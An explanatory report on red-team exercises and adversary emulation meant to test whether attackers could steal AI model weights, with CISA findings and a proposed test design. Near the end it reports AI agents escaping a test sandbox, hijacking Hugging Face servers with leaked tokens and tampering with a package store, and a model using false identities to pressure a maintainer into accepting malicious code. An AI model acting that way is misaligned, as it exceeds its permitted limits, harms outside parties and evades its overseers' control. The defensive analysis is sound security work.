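In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculated the risks of nine kinds of cyberattack from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these quantities in one of the scenarios. Language models playing the part of experts also supplied estimates, which a human expert checked for implausible values. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They estimated AI's effect from its scores on two hacking benchmarks, neither of which measures how well a model can persuade an employee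 to reveal a password.

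## Exercises that imitate real attackers

A phishing experiment usually ends when someone clicks a link or enters a password, so it can't show whether an attacker could use a stolen login to reach a model. To find out, a company can pay people to attack it and see how far they get. These tests have several names, which people in the industry often use loosely.

### Scans, penetration tests and emulation

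In a vulnerability scan, a program checks computers against a list of known flaws, such as missing updates. The scan can run every night, but it doesn't show what an intruder could do with the flaws. In a penetration test, people try to exploit weaknesses in an agreed system, such as a customer login page. They usually look for as many weaknesses as they can in the time allowed, and the security team often knows about the test in advance.

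In a red-team exercise, the testers are given a goal, such as reading a particular file, and choose their own route to it. Most of the defenders don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether anyone notices. Adversary emulation is stricter, because the testers imitate the documented behaviour of a particular real attacker. It shows a company how it would fare against a group that might attack it, but not how it would fare against methods the group hasn't used yet. Either kind of exercise can begin as an assumed breach, in which the company gives the testers a login to start from.

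AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to get a model to produce harmful answers. A developer can therefore truthfully report months of red-teaming even if nobody has tried to steal its weights.

### From reports on a group to a test plan

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are purposes such as getting into a network or finding passwords, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. It also has a page for each known group of attackers, listing the techniques that published reports attribute to it. A related catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning training data or using a model's answers to copy it. Its case studies include researchers' demonstrations, so an entry in ATLAS doesn't prove that criminals use the technique.

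To plan an emulation, the testers choose a group that might want the company's models, collect reports about it and match each reported action to a technique. They then put the techniques in a realistic order and find a harmless substitute for each. For a criminal group that deceives help desks, part of the plan might look like this:

| What the group does | Purpose in the catalogue | Harmless version | What the company measures |
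|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as an employee on the phone | Getting in | A tester asks the help desk to reset a volunteer's account | Whether staff carry out the identity check |
| Logs in with the account | Getting in | The tester uses the account from an unfamiliar device | Time until an alert |
| Searches documents for passwords | Finding credentials | The tester looks for dummy passwords planted in advance | Whether opening one raises an alarm |
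| Copies files out | Taking data | The tester sends out a dummy file | How much leaves before somebody stops it |

The catalogue can only include behaviour that somebody has detected and published. Attacks by well-resourced states rarely become public, so an exercise that imitates an intelligence service is probably less accurate than one that imitates a criminal group.

Bank regulators have built schemes around such tests. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018. Both divide the work among people with different interests. One firm studies who might attack the bank and writes the scenarios, and a separate team carries them out on the bank's live systems. A small control group inside the bank knows about the test and can stop it, but the bank's defenders don't know. The regulator follows the test and can object if it is too easy.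 A bank that did all this itself would be tempted to choose scenarios it expected to pass.

The attack phase in TIBER-EU typically lasts around three months. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they can still test the later defences. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together. An AI developer could copy most of this voluntarily, but would need an outsider to play the regulator's part.

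### What CISA's testers found

Some of the most detailed public results come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests federal agencies and, on request, companies that run critical infrastructure. None of the organisations in its reports develops AI models, but the reports show what happens after an attacker obtains a login.

In 2022, CISA staged an attack on a large infrastructure organisation with several sites (CISA, 2023). The CyberWire's *CISA red-teams critical infrastructure* (2023) reports that the testers reached two workstations through spear phishing and moved on through the network, but multi-factor authentication and a lack of time kept them out of the most sensitive systems. The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught* (2023) adds that the organisation had mature security. Its staff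 still noticed nothing in three months, even when the testers tried to provoke a reaction.

A 2023 test of a federal agency comes close to directly comparing deception with software flaws. CISA took complete control of one part of the agency's network through an unpatched web server, but it couldn't cross into the Windows network, where most staff worked, because it had no credentials there. It gained a workstation on that network when one employee opened a phishing message. The testers then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the accounts had administrator rights, and their passwords hadn't been changed in over eight years. The testers used this access to take over the whole Windows network and move into partner organisations.

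The flaw and the phishing message each gave the testers a way in, and the forgotten passwords gave them most of their further access. CISA thought a real attacker could probably have crossed over without phishing, by guessing weak passwords or buying stolen ones. The tested agency's defenders missed the entire first phase, including an afternoon when a fault in the testers' software sent out 8 gigabytes of traffic, a rate at which a terabyte would take 125 afternoons.

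Phishing failed in the test that CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes. The testers sent tailored messages to 13 people at an infrastructure organisation. One of them (about 8%) ran two malicious files, but a technical control the testers hadn't known about blocked both. With so few targets, the true share of people who would run such files could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 36%.

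The testers got in anyway, through a backdoor that was probably left over from earlier security testing on a web server. They soon took 61 private keys and a working password from employees' home folders, and about two weeks after entering they controlled the Windows network. The defenders did better than most. After CISA told them about the vulnerable server, they shut down much of the intrusion, and they spotted one stolen key because it was used at unusual times. The control group eventually asked the defenders to only watch so that the test could continue.

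CISA's most recent results, from August 2026, cover simultaneous tests of two organisations. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers took full control of both networks and got into both cloud environments. One security team began isolating affected machines within minutes. Paganini writes that the other organisation never detected the attack, but eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that it received alerts and largely let the attack continue. Both accounts could be right if the alerts arrived and nobody recognised what they meant.

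These reports support the claim about keys better than the claim about deception. In the 2023 and *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* tests, credentials left unsecured inside the network gave the testers far more access than their original foothold did. Most of those credentials weren't public, so an attacker needed another way into the network to find them. CISA also has reason to publish the exercises with the most instructive failures, so these five organisations are a poor guide to the average.

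### A simulated Scattered Spider

MITRE's own evaluations test security products rather than companies. The 2025 round imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group, and Scattered Spider, a criminal group that MITRE (2025) describes as known for social engineering, evading second login factors and moving quickly through cloud systems. Eleven vendors took part. According to Sophos, the two attacks had 16 steps, divided into 90 substeps.

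Sophos (2025) announced that its product had detected 100% of the smaller steps. ESET reported a detection score of 66.67% but a perfect score for blocking attacks. The lower detection score doesn't necessarily make ESET's product worse. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* points out that ESET's product produced only a handful of alerts for each attack, while Sophos's produced hundreds. A tired analyst may well miss the important alert among hundreds, as someone at CISA's second organisation perhaps did. Sophos's product was also one of three that blocked activity in a test where everything was harmless.

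MITRE doesn't rank the products. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned after the previous round that vendors who boast of 100% are probably showing selected results or using settings no real company would use. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) repeats the warning and reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne had withdrawn.

Two of Forrester's observations matter more for an AI developer than the scores. Many products had a blind spot for devices that a company doesn't manage, such as a contractor's laptop. MITRE also dropped a test in which the attacker changed how a login service trusts other services, because the attack was too hard to tell from ordinary administration. An attacker who has deceived an administrator can also make changes that look like ordinary administration.

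The evaluation provides little evidence about Scattered Spider's best-known skill, deceiving help-desk workers over the phone. MITRE built the network itself, so there was no real help-desk worker to deceive. The results concern what a product detects once the attacker is active in the network.

### An exercise for an AI company

An AI developer could combine these methods in an exercise whose one goal is to copy a harmless marker file that stands in for the weights. The developer would put the file in the same storage as a real checkpoint, with the same encryption and permissions. The file would contain a random string, and a tester who can report that string has proved that the same route would reach the weights.

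No egress limit would stop a file that small, so the company also needs a dummy file about the size of the model, filled with random data so that it doesn't compress. To test whether an intruder could alter a model, the testers can try to add a marker to a copy of the model store that no customer downloads from.

The testers would start from four places:

| Starting point | What the testers get | Who has to agree | What the company learns |
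|---|---|---|---|
| An MLOps engineer's login | A working session on a company laptop | The developer and the engineer | Whether one person's permissions reach the weights, and whether a second approval holds |
| A vendor's account | An account like those of the vendor's staff | The developer and the vendor | Whether an account for a narrow task opens anything else |
| A deployer's account | A customer administrator's account | The developer, and the deployer if the test touches its systems | Whether a customer can get anything besides answers |
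| A leaked deploy key | A key with the usual permissions | The developer, and the code host if its rules require it | What the key can read or replace |

The testers can receive the real key privately, while the company posts a decoy key with no permissions and measures how long its scanners take to notice it. Nobody should publish a working key as a test, since strangers would find it too.

**Consent.** A senior executive has to authorise the exercise in writing, and the company's lawyers should check the cloud provider's rules. The engineer who lends a login should be a volunteer who can withdraw. As in the bank schemes, a control group of a few people knows everything about the exercise and answers the phone at any hour. The group must also be able to tell the test from a real attack. CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw CISA used against the federal agency,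 so testers and real intruders could plausibly be in the same system.

The testers may not open real weights or customer data, change anything that customers use, or contact employees through private accounts. On phone calls, they may pretend to have lost a hardware key but may not invent a medical emergency or threaten anyone's job. At the end, the testers remove their tools and the company cancels every credential it issued for the exercise. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes testers who got in through something an earlier test had apparently left behind.

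The exercise stops if a tester reaches real weights or customer data by accident, if a service slows down, if signs of a real intruder appear, or if the control group can't be reached. Any member of the control group can stop it without giving a reason. More than one person should have to approve a restart. If the defenders catch the testers early, the control group records the success and can then let the testers continue from a later point in the attack to test the company's other defences.

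**Measures.** "The testers got in" is too crude a result to be of much use. A scale of depth tells the company more:

0. The account opened only what its owner needs for work.
1. The testers found another person's credentials or documents.
2. They controlled a system that can read the marker.
3. They read the marker.
4. They got the large dummy file out.

The company should record two times at each level, one until somebody noticed and one until somebody cut off access. Together with the speed of the connection, these give the share of a model that a thief would have got away with:

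share copied = speed × (time to notice + time to cut off) ÷ size of the model

If defenders take five hours to notice a theft and another hour to stop it, a thief with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can copy about 27% of a one-terabyte model. At 1 megabit per second, the thief can copy about 0.3%. An exercise that ends at level 4 with a tiny share copied may be a better result than one that ends at level 3 with no alert.

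### What twenty failures prove

Suppose the testers make 20 attempts and never reach the marker. This doesn't mean that the chance of success is zero. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the largest p that remains believable at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

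Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. At any higher rate, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. An attacker with a 14% chance per attempt would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
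| 299 | 1% |

In the invented attack path, a phisher who already had an engineer's login had a 6% chance of completing the theft. At a company with the same weaknesses, there is about a 29% chance that 20 such attempts would produce no complete theft, and executives might then conclude that a stolen login was harmless.

The true limit is usually higher than the table suggests, because the attempts aren't independent. The same testers try the same ideas against the same night shift. If the 20 attempts include only five different ones, the limit rises from 14% to 45%. Spreading 20 attempts evenly over the four starting points also leaves only five for each. The figure applies to these testers and their budget, so it is a poor guide to the chances of an intelligence service that can work on an attack for a year.

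A successful theft is much easier to interpret than a failed attempt. Stealing the marker even once proves that a path exists, and the company can then close it. Exercises are therefore more useful for finding such paths than for certifying that none exist.

### Whether developers test this

AI developers mostly disclose only that they test their security. For example, Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for Irregular, disclose that the firm provides red-teaming to frontier AI laboratories. OpenAI says it is expanding its existing red-team processes, but not what the testers tried or how far they got. An outsider can't tell from such statements whether the testers ever phoned the help desk or were allowed to target the storage that holds the weights.

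The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming as the field's second most cost-effective priority. Irregular could profit from this recommendation, but it is still sensible, because without an agreed standard a company can call almost anything a red-team exercise.

### When AI agents attacked by themselves

The most detailed public account of an intruder inside an AI developer's research systems describes an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards off and supposedly no internet access. The models sought the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

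According to OpenAI, the models used previously unknown flaws in an internal store of software packages to reach the internet. There they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, including 14 in a single dataset. They used these tokens, together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run programs on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to administrator-level control of several groups of servers. The Decoder reports that the models took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models.

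The models did all this without deceiving anyone at Hugging Face. This counts against the claim that deception is always the shortest route, but it fits the other half of the claim, about leaked keys, because the models began by using them. However, those keys belonged to ordinary users, and the models needed the software flaws to gain control of the servers. The models were also being tested on software exploitation, so their choice of route doesn't show what a human thief would find easiest.

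Inside OpenAI, the models in separate runs gained administrator control of part of the research environment and obtained tokens for the service that stores its secrets. In another run, a model replaced a trusted program in the package store with its own version, tampering that could corrupt a pipeline. OpenAI found no sign that anything had run the replacement. Its account of what the models reached in its own systems doesn't mention weights.

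OpenAI reacted slowly. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, responders found that the models had administrator control of it. The tests resumed on 7 July, the models were back on the internet the next day, and OpenAI shut the tests down only after another alert on 19 July. In those last 11 days, a 100-megabit-per-second connection could have carried nearly 12 terabytes. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Exercises need the same rule, so that teams pause by default and need a good reason to continue.

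In the same month, models under test at the UK AI Security Institute did try deception. The institute had given seven models a security challenge and deliberately left them connected to the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which broke the limits in 21% of its 43 runs.

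In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor told it not to. Some of the runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by the intended route.

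Telling the model more might not have helped. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude models believed testers who told them they were in a simulation with no internet, when a configuration error had connected them to it.

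AI agents are attractive as testers because they can make the hundreds of attempts a company needs if it wants to push the 14% down to 1%. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, though, so 300 attempts may be worth far fewer independent ones. The larger problem is that an agent may not follow a limit written in its instructions. The network itself has to block everything outside the test, someone has to check that it does before each run, and live monitoring has to be able to end the run without waiting for a person to answer a message. An agent also shouldn't be able to message people who haven't agreed to take part. The UK institute noticed the attempted attack through general security monitoring and then stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

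### Routes that testers may not take

Even a good exercise leaves out some of the routes real attackers use, because it needs the consent of whoever owns the target. The hackers who targeted OpenAI in 2024 emailed employees at their personal addresses as well as their work ones. An employer can authorise a simulated attack on its own mail system but not on an employee's private account, which belongs to the employee and runs on another company's servers.

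Bribery is just as hard to test. Offering an engineer real money would damage working relations, and one engineer's response wouldn't predict another's. The company can still find out how much a bribed engineer could take by having testers start from an engineer's login, which gives them the same access.

An exercise can't include vendors who haven't agreed to it, though they may be the weakest point. CISA notes that paths between organisations are "rarely identified or tested" because of divided ownership and legal agreements. It was able to follow such a path in 2023 because it has legal authority to test federal agencies with or without their permission. A private developer has no such authority over its suppliers, so its contracts with them would have to allow testing.

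An assumed breach also skips the deception, so its result has to be multiplied by the chance that an attacker gets a login. That chance was 70% in the invented example with ordinary logins. If 20 attempts from an engineer's login produce no thefts, the whole attack could still succeed up to 9.7% of the time. Hardware keys lower that limit to about 0.5%, even though the exercise's result stays the same. The phishing messages that companies send their staff for training don't test the deception well, because they rarely involve a phone call or a help desk.

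### Auditors and embedded assessors

In the autumn of 2026, developers began giving more outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic compares them to examiners inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope and publish independently.

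These organisations mainly study how models behave and work internally, which takes different skills from talking a help desk into replacing a hardware key. Inviting such an assessor also isn't the same as commissioning an attack. An assessor with an employee's access could still ask whether the company has run an exercise like the one above, and read the unpublished results.

The audits that six companies have agreed with the White House might go further. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether auditors will have to test staff, vendors and keys or only read the policies about them. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study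 ranked protocols for such audits seventh among priorities in AI security. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a company requires hardware keys, but would have to phone the help desk to find out how it responds when somebody claims to have lost one.

Each outside assessor with a login gives attackers another account to target. The assessor METR has already lost an API key and been the target of a sustained hacking campaign. A developer that gives assessors the same access as employees should therefore include attacks that start from assessors' accounts in its next exercise.
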